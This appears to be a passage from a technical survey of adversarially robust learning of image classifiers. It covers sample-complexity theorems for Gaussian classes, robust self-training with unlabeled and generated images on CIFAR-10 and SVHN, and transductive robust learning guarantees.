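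### Why ten labels are enough for accuracy but not for robustness

The averaging classifier multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average as its weights. The multiplication flips the inputs from the cloud at −μ, so every term is μ plus noise. Averaging n terms reduces the noise variance to σ²/n, so the cosine is very nearly 1/√(1 + σ²/n). The table applies this formula to the example.

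| Labels | Cosine | Distance from boundary, in standard deviations | Distance after attack | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 | −19 | 16% | about 100% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3 | −17 | 0.08% | about 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 10 | −10 | about 10⁻²³ | about 100% |
| 25,000 | 0.45 | 45 | 25 | about 0 | about 0 |

With 1,000 labels, the classifier almost never errs on unaltered inputs, but the attacker can make it err on almost every input. The attack reduces these classifiers' margins by about 20 standard deviations instead of 25 because the noise makes their weights uneven.

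For the classifier to withstand the attack, the cosine has to be about as large as r. The cosine grows as √n/σ as long as n is much smaller than σ², so robustness requires on the order of r²σ² labels. Carmon and colleagues write the same quantity as n₀·r²√(p/n₀). They prove that n₀ labels bring the expected ordinary error to at most 1/3, and that 4r²σ² labels bring the expected robust error to at most 0.1%. In the example, n₀ is 10 and 4r²σ² is 25,000.

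The different error targets exaggerate the 2,500-fold gap in labels. By the same error formulas, reaching an ordinary error of 0.1% takes about 100 labels, while reaching a robust error of 0.1% takes about 5,600, nearly 60 times as many.

The result applies only if r²√(p/n₀) exceeds a constant that Carmon and colleagues do not specify. Here r²√(p/n₀) is 625, and the table shows that this is large enough. Their printed proof mistakenly includes an extra factor of 2 that would leave the classifier no margin after the attack, but the lemma behind it gives the stated result without that factor.

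### Why no other learner gets by with a few labels

Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every learner, linear or not. They draw each coordinate of μ at random from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A learner with at most r²σ²/(8 ln p) labeled examples then has an average robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/p), which is at best barely better than always giving the same answer. In the example, 37 labels are therefore not enough for any learner to do much better than that on average.

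The attacker in the proof uses the training examples and ignores the classifier. The best estimate of μ from n examples is their average, shrunk toward zero by the factor n/(n + σ²). With 37 examples, a typical coordinate of this estimate is about 0.02, and the largest of the billion coordinates is about 0.12. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.25, so it can subtract the whole estimate from inputs with label +1 and add it to inputs with label −1. Given the training examples, the altered inputs have the same distribution under both labels, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The constant 8 is larger than necessary, since the same argument shows that even 100 labels are too few.

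The theorem needs μ to be drawn at random, although Carmon and colleagues omit this condition when they restate the theorem. If μ were fixed, a learner could ignore the data and always output the right weights.

The factor ln p also limits where the theorem proves a gap. With n₀ = 10 and r = 0.25, the bound exceeds 10 labels only when p is above about 50 million, whereas a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates.

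### Replacing labels with unlabeled inputs

Carmon and colleagues' self-training procedure uses the averaging rule twice:

1. Average the labeled examples to get a first classifier.
2. Pseudo-label every unlabeled input with this classifier.
3. Average the pseudo-labeled inputs in the same way to get the final classifier.

GRASS needs a robust learner in its second stage, but in this Gaussian example ordinary averaging is enough, because a better estimate of μ makes the classifier both more accurate and more robust.

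They prove that n₀ labels and 288r²σ² unlabeled inputs bring the expected robust error to at most 0.1%, again if r²√(p/n₀) is large enough. In the example, 10 labels and 1.8 million unlabeled inputs replace 25,000 labels.

The procedure works even though the first classifier mislabels 16% of the inputs. An input with the right pseudo-label contributes μ to the average, and one with the wrong pseudo-label contributes −μ. With 84% right and 16% wrong, the average is 0.68μ plus noise. The mistakes shorten the vector but do not change its direction, and the length of the weight vector does not affect the sign of the weighted sum. The terms would cancel only if the first classifier were right half of the time.

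Pseudo-labels could also do harm because they depend on the noise, but only on its component along the first classifier's weights. In the 999,999,999 perpendicular directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label and averages out.

Because the signal shrinks to 0.68 of its size, the learner needs about 1/0.68², or 2.1, times as many pseudo-labeled inputs as labeled ones to reach the same cosine, so about 54,000 unlabeled inputs would match the 25,000 labels. The theorem's constant is larger because its proof relies on only a sixth of μ surviving and allows for twice the expected noise. With all 1.8 million inputs, the average input is about 94 standard deviations from the boundary before the attack and 71 after it.

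### How this fits with the worst-case bounds

Hanneke and Shaeiri contrast this gap with their worst-case bounds. The two results are compatible because the Gaussian source is far from the worst case. For linear classifiers with p = 10⁹ and an error target of 0.1%, the worst-case bound d/ε is about 10¹² labels, ignoring constants. With the Gaussian source, ordinary learning at this error takes about 100 labels and robust learning takes at most 25,000.

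The whole-set dimension VC_U does not predict the saving either. Gaussian inputs can lie arbitrarily far from the origin, so p + 1 points can be spaced widely enough for linear classifiers to label their entire perturbation sets in every way. VC_U therefore equals d, and GRASS has no advantage in its worst-case bound. Unlabeled data helps here because the inputs with each label form their own cluster, so a learner can find the line through μ and −μ from the inputs alone.

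The gap can disappear with a different data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, where each coordinate matches a hidden pattern for the input's class slightly more than half of the time. One label is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any attack with r below 1, so it needs only one label for robustness too.

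The gap also depends on having fewer examples than coordinates. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Unlabeled Data Help*, studied the case where examples far outnumber coordinates and the form of the relationship between inputs and label probabilities is known. The worst-case excess error then scales as p divided by the number of labels, with or without an attacker, and plain unlabeled inputs reduce it by at most a constant factor.

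Unlabeled inputs do improve the rate if they come with extra attributes that are independent of the input once the label is known. Xing and colleagues give the example of predicting a person's gender from their hairstyle, using photos that also show the face. A learner can first learn to predict the face from the hairstyle, which requires no gender labels, and then learn to predict gender from the predicted face.

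### Getting by with one label

Three other groups published similar results in 2019. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) proved that, with the same self-training procedure, one label and on the order of r²√p unlabeled inputs bring the robust error to at most 1%. Their proof requires σ to be at most p^(1/4)/32, which is about 5.6 for p = 10⁹. With so little noise, a classifier trained on one label makes almost no ordinary errors, so almost all of the pseudo-labels are right. Eight labels would then be enough for robustness without unlabeled data, so the saving becomes large only for much larger p.

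*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses principal component analysis instead of pseudo-labels. The learner finds the direction along which the unlabeled inputs have the largest total squared length. This direction is close to that of the line through the two clouds, and one labeled input then shows which end has label +1.

Their theorem allows r up to ½ but requires on the order of p unlabeled inputs, a billion in the example. This requirement appears to be an artifact of the proof. The standard formula for principal components in high dimensions gives a cosine of 0.45 for 25,000 unlabeled inputs, the same as averaging 25,000 labeled ones. Along that direction, a labeled input lies about 45 standard deviations from zero on the side of its class, so one label determines the sign. One label and 25,000 unlabeled inputs would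 be enough.

Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, use a different attacker, who can shift the whole distribution of inputs up to a fixed limit. Their learner gives unlabeled inputs soft labels, which are probabilities instead of definite answers, and chooses these labels according to the loss under attack.

*Robust Alignment* (2026) proposes another estimator for the Gaussian source. It closes the gap with on the order of √p unlabeled inputs, the same dependence on p as in the 2019 result.

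### Unlabeled data from other sources

Unlabeled inputs collected cheaply will include some that are irrelevant to the task. Carmon and colleagues model this by drawing only a share α of the unlabeled inputs from the two clouds, while the rest are noise centered at zero. The first classifier pseudo-labels the irrelevant inputs too, but they add no signal to the average.

The signal therefore shrinks to α times its size, so the learner needs 1/α² times as many unlabeled inputs in total and 1/α times as many relevant ones. If a tenth are relevant, the theorem requires 180 million unlabeled inputs instead of 1.8 million, including 18 million relevant ones. Carmon and colleagues also prove that self-training can't avoid the factor 1/α² when all coordinates of μ are equal.

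The unlabeled inputs might instead form two clouds in slightly different places. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measures how far each cloud's center has moved, as a share of the distance between the two unlabeled clouds. If this share is below a constant of at most 1/4, self-training still reaches a robust error of 1% with a fixed number of labels and on the order of r²√p·log p unlabeled inputs. If it is 1/2 or more, the robust error can be 49% or higher. For example, if the unlabeled clouds lie along a line at right angles to μ, a classifier that learned this line would do no better than chance.

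Data from a distant source can still help if the same few coordinates are relevant in both sources. Deng and colleagues use the unlabeled inputs to find those coordinates, then average the labeled inputs on them alone. With k relevant coordinates, the number of labels needed grows as √k instead of √p, up to a logarithmic factor.

They also state that shifted data can lead to a lower robust error than data from the original source. In their example, every coordinate of the center is 2r for the original source and r for the shifted one. The two centers point in the same direction, and only the direction of the weights matters. By the error formulas above, the shifted data can match the original data in the limit of many inputs, but it should not do better because its signal is weaker.

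The results so far assume that the clouds are far apart compared with the noise. Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues (2023), in *Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization*, allow them to overlap. Their learner minimizes a robust loss on the labeled inputs plus a penalty on the unlabeled ones, which it labels with its current classifier. This penalty pushes the boundary away from regions with many inputs. Their attacker has no fixed limit on how much it can change each coordinate, but it is penalized more the farther it moves an input.

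Their clearest comparison of labeled and unlabeled data is for ordinary error. With m labels, their bound improves on the standard supervised one when there are on the order of m²/p unlabeled inputs and the shift between the sources is at most on the order of p/m. Coming within ε of the best linear classifier takes on the order of p/ε labels instead of p/ε², plus on the order of p/ε⁶ unlabeled inputs from the original source. For p = 200 and ε = 10%, ignoring constants, this means 2,000 labels instead of 20,000, plus 200 million unlabeled inputs.

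Their simulations needed far less data than these bounds suggest. With 200 coordinates, a classifier trained on 10 labels was 59% accurate on unaltered inputs. Adding 10,000 unlabeled inputs raised its accuracy to 82% when they came from the same source, and to 81% when they came from a source whose center had moved by half the length of μ. A classifier trained on 10,000 labels was 83% accurate.

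## Robust self-training of image classifiers

In the Gaussian example, a learner with ten labels pseudo-labeled a large set of inputs and then averaged them. In 2019, Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. applied the same idea to neural networks, replacing averaging with adversarial training. Carmon et al. named the procedure robust self-training.

Both groups worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes such as frogs and deer, with 50,000 labeled training images. The attacker may change each pixel value, which runs from 0 to 255, by up to 8. Researchers attack every test image and report the share that the network still classifies correctly. This accuracy under attack estimates one minus the robust error, and it can only be too high, because a better attack might succeed where theirs failed.

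### The algorithm and its loss

Robust self-training has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labeled images.
2. Pseudo-label every unlabeled image with that network.
3. Train a second network on all the images with a loss that rewards robustness.

The first network only has to label natural images, so it is trained in the ordinary way, which gives the best accuracy on them but no resistance to attack.

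Ordinary training minimizes −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x. For the second network, Carmon and colleagues used the loss of an earlier supervised method called TRADES, which adds a term for stability:

−log p(y | x) + β · max over z in U(x) of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | z) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The first term corresponds to the part of the robust error that comes from misclassifying x, and the second to the part that comes from changing the answer within U(x). Only the first term uses the label.

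The weight β is 6, so stability counts heavily in the loss. Suppose there are two labels, the network gives the right one a probability of 0.9, and an attacker can lower this to 0.5. The first term of the loss is then 0.11, and the second, for stability, is 6 × 0.37, or 2.2.

Computing the maximum exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the training procedure approximates it with ten small steps. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that increases the divergence, then moves the image back into U(x) if it has left. The loss on pseudo-labeled images has a weight of 0.1, so 500,000 of them together count as much as the 50,000 labeled ones.

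Uesato and colleagues tested three variants. The first uses fixed pseudo-labels for adversarial training. The second uses no pseudo-labels and only penalizes unstable predictions on the unlabeled images. The third combines the two and performed best.

### What 500,000 unlabeled images added

Carmon and colleagues took their unlabeled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by entering words into image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled part of it, but most of the rest shows none of the ten classes. They therefore trained a classifier with an eleventh output for "none of these", removed near-copies of the test images, and kept the 50,000 remaining images that the classifier scored highest for each class. They estimate that 5% to 10% of the selected images were irrelevant, and many of the supposed frogs and deer were neither. The network that supplied the pseudo-labels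 was 96.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test images.

The table gives the results under the strongest attack that they report for each network.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-training with the same unlabeled images | 96.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, labels only | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES, labels only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% |

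The TRADES network in the table is slightly larger than theirs. When they trained their own network with the TRADES settings and no unlabeled data, its accuracy under attack fell toward the end of training while its ordinary accuracy kept rising, which is known as robust overfitting. Stopping training early gave 54.1% accuracy under attack. This overfitting did not happen when they trained with the unlabeled images.

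The 62.5% was somewhat too high. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that usually gives a lower accuracy than researchers first reported. The RobustBench documentation lists the same network at 59.53%.

Carmon and colleagues also measured robustness in a way that does not depend on which attacks people have tried. They trained a network to give stable answers under random noise, then at test time classified many noisy copies of each image and took the most frequent label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no attack within a certain radius can change the result. For pixel changes of up to 2, the unlabeled images raised the guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% and ordinary accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%.

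Two simpler alternatives did not work nearly as well. Standard ways of varying the labeled images, such as masking out a square, reached at most 51.2% accuracy under attack. The other drops the pseudo-labels and only penalizes unstable predictions on the unlabeled images, which is close to the one-run approximation of the 2020 learner of Ashtiani and colleagues. It reached 56.5%, about 6 points less than robust self-training. Carmon and colleagues suggest that accurate pseudo-labels give the network a direct signal, whereas a robustly trained network never becomes accurate enough to learn well from its own predictions. Uesato and colleagues also found the variant without pseudo-labels weaker on CIFAR-10 once there was plenty of unlabeled data, but it did about as well on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

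### How accurate the pseudo-labels must be

SVHN has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra images, all labeled, so pseudo-labels can be compared directly with true ones. Carmon and colleagues trained one network on the core images alone, one on the core images plus the extra images with pseudo-labels, and one on the core images plus the extra images with their true labels. The attacker could change pixel values by up to 4.

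| Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 pseudo-labeled images | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 images with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The extra data raised accuracy under attack by 11.1 points, of which only 0.4 came from using true labels. The pseudo-labels were wrong on 1.6% of the extra images.

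Uesato and colleagues made a similar comparison with far fewer labels, keeping 4,000 labels from CIFAR-10 and treating up to 32,000 other training images as unlabeled. Accuracy under attack was 32.5% with the labeled data alone, 54.1% with the unlabeled images added, and 55.5% when those images had their true labels. For SVHN, with 1,000 labels, 60,000 unlabeled images and a smaller attack radius, the corresponding accuracies were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%.

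They describe this as over 95% of the improvement that labeled examples bring. The share calculated from their figures is slightly lower, at 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN. The higher percentages in their text appear to come from dividing one accuracy by the other without first subtracting the baseline accuracy from each.

In another experiment they varied the quality of the pseudo-labels by training the first network on between 500 and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. They then trained the second network on 4,000 labeled and 16,000 pseudo-labeled images. Accuracy under attack hardly changed between pseudo-label error rates of 7% and 23%, and even at 48% it was 6.3 points higher than without unlabeled data. When they used pseudo-labels for ordinary training instead, each extra point of pseudo-label error reduced accuracy by about 0.8 points.

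Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the kind of error robust networks make. An adversarially trained network from 2017 was 87% accurate on natural images and 46% accurate under attack. Of its 54 points of robust error, 13 came from misclassified natural images and 41 from correct answers that the attacker could change. Unlabeled images can reduce this second part even if the labels assigned to them are wrong.

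The SVHN results fit this explanation well because the pseudo-labeled images reduced the robust error by 10.7 points, of which 8.3 came from greater stability. The CIFAR-10 results fit it less well. Robust self-training reduced the robust error by 8.4 points compared with the early-stopped network of the same size, which had an ordinary accuracy of 84.5%, but 5.2 of those points came from classifying more natural images correctly.

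Robust self-training can also work with far fewer than 50,000 true labels. Carmon and colleagues kept the labels of only 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, added the other images to their unlabeled set, and matched the best supervised network. With 2,000 labels, they came within 2 points of it. These counts somewhat understate the labels needed, because the classifier that selected the unlabeled images had learned from all 50,000 labels.

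### How many unlabeled images, and how relevant

In experiments by Carmon and colleagues, 100,000 unlabeled images gave about half the gain of 500,000. With only 40,000, the network did worse than the supervised one. They suspect that the training settings, which they kept the same for every set size, did not suit such a small one. They warn against reading a trend into the results.

To test how much the images' relevance matters, they replaced part of the 500,000 selected images with random ones from the same collection and trained a smaller network on each mixture. With 80% selected images the gain was about as large as with 100%, and with 50% it was still noticeable. With only random images, adversarial training gained almost nothing, though its results did not get worse. Training with random noise was more sensitive, and its results got worse when 20% or fewer of the images were relevant.

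The Gaussian theorem is a rough guide to these results. In it, the number of unlabeled inputs needed grows as 1/α² when a share α of them is relevant. By that rule, 500,000 images of which half are relevant are equivalent to 125,000 fully relevant ones, so they should produce roughly half of the gain.

Uesato and colleagues selected images from the same collection and found that adding more of them could give worse results. They kept images whose search word matched a CIFAR-10 class and ranked them by an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence. The table shows the results of adding these images to all 50,000 labeled ones, under a standard 20-step attack and a stronger one called MultiTargeted. The first row is TRADES.

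| Unlabeled images | Ordinary accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

They attribute the drop at 500,000 to irrelevant images. Carmon and colleagues gained several points with the same number of images from the same source. Their selection classifier had learned to recognize irrelevant images, which may explain the difference, but the two groups also used different losses and training settings.

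In the table, the gain with 200,000 images was 5.1 points under the standard attack but 0.8 under the stronger one. Using a network with 106 layers instead of 34 increased the gain under the stronger attack to 3.7 points, because the smaller network could no longer fit the enlarged training set.

The source of the unlabeled images also mattered when Uesato and colleagues had only 4,000 labels. Accuracy under attack was 48.6% with 32,000 unlabeled images from the web collection and 54.1% with unlabeled images from CIFAR-10 itself.

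### Generated images in place of collected ones

Since 2021, generative models have been the main source of extra training images. Gowal and colleagues trained a generator on only the CIFAR-10 training images, used it to produce 100 million new images, and pseudo-labeled these with an ordinary classifier. This is robust self-training with generated rather than collected images. A copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website lists a small network trained this way at 58.63% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point below the larger network of Carmon and colleagues.

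In 2023 Wang and colleagues switched to a better diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Their recipe is still the basis for most work on the problem. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares networks trained with different numbers of generated images, and the table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results. A Wide ResNet is a common type of image network, and the numbers in its name give its depth and then its width.

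| Generated images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 20 million | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | Wide ResNet 70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 94.4% | 71.3% |

The rows for 1 million and 20 million images use the same network, but training is six times as long with 20 million. Longer training alone probably explains little of the 4-point gain, since doubling the training length at 1 million images added only 0.6 points.

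Huang and colleagues also train the classifier so that its internal features resemble those of the diffusion model. This raised the transformer's ordinary accuracy to 95.1% and its accuracy under AutoAttack to 72.0%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger images, they allowed the attacker to change pixel values by up to 4. Adding 4 million generated images raised one network's accuracy under attack from 49.4% to 54.3%, and matching the features raised it to 56.4%.

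The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a very large Wide ResNet (94-16), scores higher still, with 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). A scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues found that accuracy under attack grows with network and training set size but levels off near 90%, so there may be little room above that. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes the plateau partly to the fact that some attacked images also fool people, which makes their original labels incorrect.

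A generator trained only on the 50,000 labeled images adds no information to them, so training it, sampling from it and then training robustly on the samples is a supervised procedure in the sense of the theory. With 1 million generated images, this procedure reaches 63.4% robust accuracy on a Wide ResNet 28-10, whereas robust self-training with 500,000 collected images reached 59.5% on the same type of network in 2019. Training methods also improved in between, so the figures don't show that generated images are better than collected ones, but they do show that the 2019 supervised baseline was far from the best that 50,000 labels allow. The 2026 bounds likewise showed that earlier theoretical bounds for supervised learners were too pessimistic.

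It is less clear why generated images help so much. Huang and colleagues note that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and doubt that image quality is the main reason for the benefit. Part of the explanation is probably that a network trained on millions of different images is less prone to robust overfitting.

Pseudo-labels are still necessary for images that come without a class, such as collected images and the output of an unconditional generator. Many current generators are class-conditional, meaning they produce an image for a requested class, and that class serves as the label. This label can also be wrong if the image does not look like the requested class. It plays the same role in training as a pseudo-label and comes from a model that learned from the same labeled images.

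### The tradeoff with ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compares an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% test accuracy to an adversarially trained one with 87.3%. Both fit their training images perfectly, the second even under attack. The network is therefore flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on the training images, and it loses accuracy only on new ones.

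They built a small problem to show that a shortage of data alone can cause this. The inputs are almost always whole numbers, and the value to predict is the input plus noise. The attacker can shift an input slightly without changing the right answer, so the ideal robust function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. A straight line passes through the middle of every step and is nearly perfect on natural inputs. With 40 examples, ordinary training finds the line, while robust training has to fit flat steps around the numbers in the training data and generalizes badly to the others. With 25,000 examples, the training data covers every step, and robust training becomes more accurate than ordinary training.

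The line is already right at the whole numbers, so robust self-training uses it to label 1,000 unlabeled inputs. Robust training then learns a step around each one. The resulting function is about as accurate as the line on natural inputs, and its robust error is lower than that of ordinary or robust training on the labeled data alone.

Raghunathan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and found that the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training shrinks as the number of training images grows. They expected more data to close it. For a Wide ResNet 28-10, the gap has since fallen from 11.5 points to 3.6. Ordinary training gives 96.0% accuracy, while robust training gives 84.5% with labeled images alone, 89.7% with 500,000 additional collected images and 92.4% with 20 million generated ones.

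Most robust networks are further behind ordinary ones. Bunzel compared 184 RobustBench entries with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust networks' ordinary accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. More data cannot remove the part of this gap that comes from attacked images with no clear right answer, and the staircase problem excludes such cases by design.

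### Comparison with GRASS

Robust self-training and GRASS, the two-stage learner of Attias and colleagues, have nearly the same structure.

| GRASS | Robust self-training |
|---|---|
| Replace each classifier in H by its partial version | No counterpart |
| Learn h₁ from the labeled sample, with a learner for partial classes | Train an ordinary network on the labeled images |
| Pseudo-label a separate unlabeled sample with h₁ | The same |
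| Run an agnostic robust learner on the pseudo-labeled sample and output its vote | Run adversarial training on the labeled and pseudo-labeled images and output one network |

Without the partial versions, the theory no longer guarantees that the number of labels scales with the whole-set dimension VC_U. It still guarantees that GRASS with an ordinary first stage has a robust error of at most η + 2β + ε/3, where β is the ordinary error of the first classifier. With true labels, the same robust learner would guarantee η + ε/3, so wrong pseudo-labels raise the guaranteed error by at most 2β.

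On CIFAR-10, β is about 4% and the robust errors are many times larger. On SVHN, where 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, the bound allows a loss of up to 3.2 points, but the measured loss was 0.4. In the label-noise experiment, where 23% were wrong, it allows a loss of up to 46 points, but Uesato and colleagues saw almost none. The bound is much larger than the measured losses because it has to cover the case where every wrong label falls where it does the most harm.

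The bound of 3η + ε, which applies when β may be as large as η, is much weaker. Nobody knows η for a class of large networks. If it were 24.7%, the error of the best current CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack, 3η would be 74%. This would rule out very little, since always giving the same answer produces an error of 90% with ten equally frequent classes. If η were 10%, as the leveling-off near 90% suggests, 3η would be 30%, which is still above the best network's error. With the same η and β at 4%, η + 2β would be 18%. For ImageNet, setting η to the 43.6% robust error of Huang and colleagues' best network would put 3η above 100%.

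Several conditions of the theorem do not hold for these networks:

- **Sample size.** The guarantee requires on the order of d/ε unlabeled inputs or more. A Wide ResNet 28-10 has about 36 million weights, and for the types of network whose VC dimension theorists have worked out, d is at least on the order of the number of weights. Half a million images are far too few for the bound to say anything.
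- **Exact robustness on the training data.** The robust learner in GRASS accounts for every point in U(x). Adversarial training considers only the points that ten gradient steps find, and a network can be wrong at points that the steps miss.
- **The number of classes.** The theorems assume two labels. The argument behind 2β works for any number, because it only counts how often two labels disagree. The sample sizes do not carry over directly, since d is defined for two labels.
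- **The source of the unlabeled data.** GRASS assumes that labeled and unlabeled inputs come from the same distribution. Web images, the easier extra images of SVHN and generated images all differ from the test images. The theorem of Deng and colleagues allows some shift, but only for Gaussian clouds.

The theorem therefore does not explain why robust self-training works on images. It does correctly identify the ordinary error of the first network as the quantity to watch. In the experiments, as in the theorem, this error can be fairly large before it does much harm.

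### One network or a vote

The supervised learners behind the 2026 bounds output a vote, whereas robust self-training outputs one network. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting would also help adversarially trained networks. One way it might help is by reducing robust overfitting.

Their proof for the realizable setting needs each voter to be right on every altered version of its training images. The CIFAR-10 network of Raghunathan and colleagues comes close, with 100% accuracy under attack on its training images and 45.8% on test images. Networks trained on large unlabeled sets may fall short, since Uesato and colleagues found low accuracy under attack even on the training images. The agnostic version of bagging allows for such errors, but it assumes that each voter makes as few as any classifier in the hypothesis class could, and gradient training does not ensure this.

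Having ten classes is less of an obstacle. If the most frequent vote at a point is wrong, at least half of the voters are still wrong there, so the counting proof still works if d is replaced by the largest number of points at which the hypothesis class can be right or wrong in every combination, for some fixed choice of correct labels. For large networks this number is probably so high that the bound is uninformative, as it is with d, and only an experiment could show whether different networks fail on the same inputs.

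Some existing defenses combine networks, though not by bagging. Carmon and colleagues compare their guaranteed accuracy with that of a cascade by Wong and colleagues, in which each network trains on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. For pixel changes of up to 2, the cascade had a guaranteed accuracy of 63.6%, against 53.9% for a single network, but its ordinary accuracy was lower (64.1% against 68.3%). The cascade trains its networks in sequence, so it resembles the boosting learner of 2019 more than bagging. MixedNUTS combines one robust network with one ordinary network. Among the 98 robust CIFAR-10 entries that Bunzel compares for pixel changes of up to 8, it has the highest ordinary accuracy, 95.2%.

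Bagging would take a lot of computation at this scale. One run of robust self-training took Carmon and colleagues 28 hours on four graphics processors in 2019, so training 100 such networks to vote would have taken 11,200 processor-hours, and classifying each new image would require running all 100.

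## Labeling a batch of attacked test inputs

The learners so far output a classifier, or a vote, that must withstand attacks on future inputs. But many systems label their inputs in batches, and an attacker must alter a batch before the learner labels it. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, designed a learner that takes advantage of this. It trains once, labels the whole batch with a single member of H, and has an error of about d·log n/n from n labeled examples. When they published it, the best bound for supervised robust learners was about d·d*/n. However, the guarantee compares the learner with classifiers that withstand a stronger attacker.

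### The order of moves

The learner and the attacker act in this order:

1. The source produces n labeled training examples and n test examples, all from the same distribution.
2. The attacker replaces each test input x with some z in U(x). The attacker knows the training set, the true test labels, the distribution and the learner's procedure.
3. The learner receives the training set and the altered test inputs, and labels all n of them.

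The learner's error is the share of the batch it mislabels when the attacker chooses the worst possible batch. The guarantee also holds if the attacker alters the training inputs, each within its own perturbation set, as long as their labels stay correct.

In supervised learning, the attacker can search for weak points after the learner has fixed its classifier. In this setting, the attacker must choose a batch before the learner chooses a classifier. The attacker can still predict that choice, so the learner needs a rule that works for every batch it might receive.

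### The rule for choosing a classifier

The learner sees an altered input z and has to consider which natural inputs could have produced it. Montasser and colleagues write the set of these inputs as U⁻¹(z), which contains every x with z in U(x). If the attacker can shift a number by up to 1 in either direction, U⁻¹(3.5) runs from 2.5 to 4.5. If the attacker can only increase the number, again by up to 1, the set runs from 2.5 to 3.5.

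The learner picks any member h of H that meets two conditions:

- For every training input z with label y, h outputs y on all of U⁻¹(z).
- For every test input z, h gives z and everything in U⁻¹(z) the same label, whichever label that is.

It then labels the test inputs with h. If the classifiers are thresholds and the attacker can shift an input by up to 1 in either direction, a training input at 3.5 with label 0 requires a threshold above 4.5. A test input at 3.5 has no label, so it rules out only thresholds greater than 2.5 and at most 4.5.

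The second condition lets the learner succeed with a member of H on classes where every supervised proper learner fails. In the earlier example, three classifiers each output 1 everywhere except at one flaw, which lies near the input a, b or c. The three inputs are far apart, and the attacker can move an input anywhere within a ball of radius r around it. Suppose the source produces only a and c, always with label 1, and the training sample contains only a. The learner discards the classifier with its flaw near a. A supervised proper learner has to guess between the other two, but the transductive learner can choose after seeing the batch. If the attacker moves c to the flaw near it, the classifier with that flaw outputs 0 there and 1 at c, so it fails the second condition. If the attacker moves c anywhere else, both remaining classifiers label it correctly.

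The 2020 learner of Ashtiani and colleagues had similar conditions, but it also had to be stable at future inputs, so the number of unlabeled inputs it needed depended on M, the VC dimension of the margin areas. The transductive learner has to be stable only at the inputs it labels, and it checks each of them directly, so its guarantee does not depend on M.

### Counting the mistakes

The realizable guarantee assumes that some h* in H has zero robust error against a stronger attacker, who can replace x with any input whose perturbation set overlaps U(x). If U(x) is a ball of radius r, the stronger attacker can move x by up to 2r.

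1. **The search succeeds.** If z is in U(x), everything in U⁻¹(z) is within reach of the stronger attacker. So h* gives the correct label on all of U⁻¹(z) for every training and test input, and it meets both conditions.
2. **The alterations drop out.** The natural input x behind a test input z is in U⁻¹(z), so the chosen classifier h gives x and z the same label. Its mistakes on the altered batch are therefore exactly its mistakes on the natural batch. By the first condition, h is also right on every natural training input. The learner never sees the natural inputs, but it does not need to.
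3. **There are few labelings.** By Sauer's lemma, H can label the 2n natural inputs in at most about (2n)^d ways.
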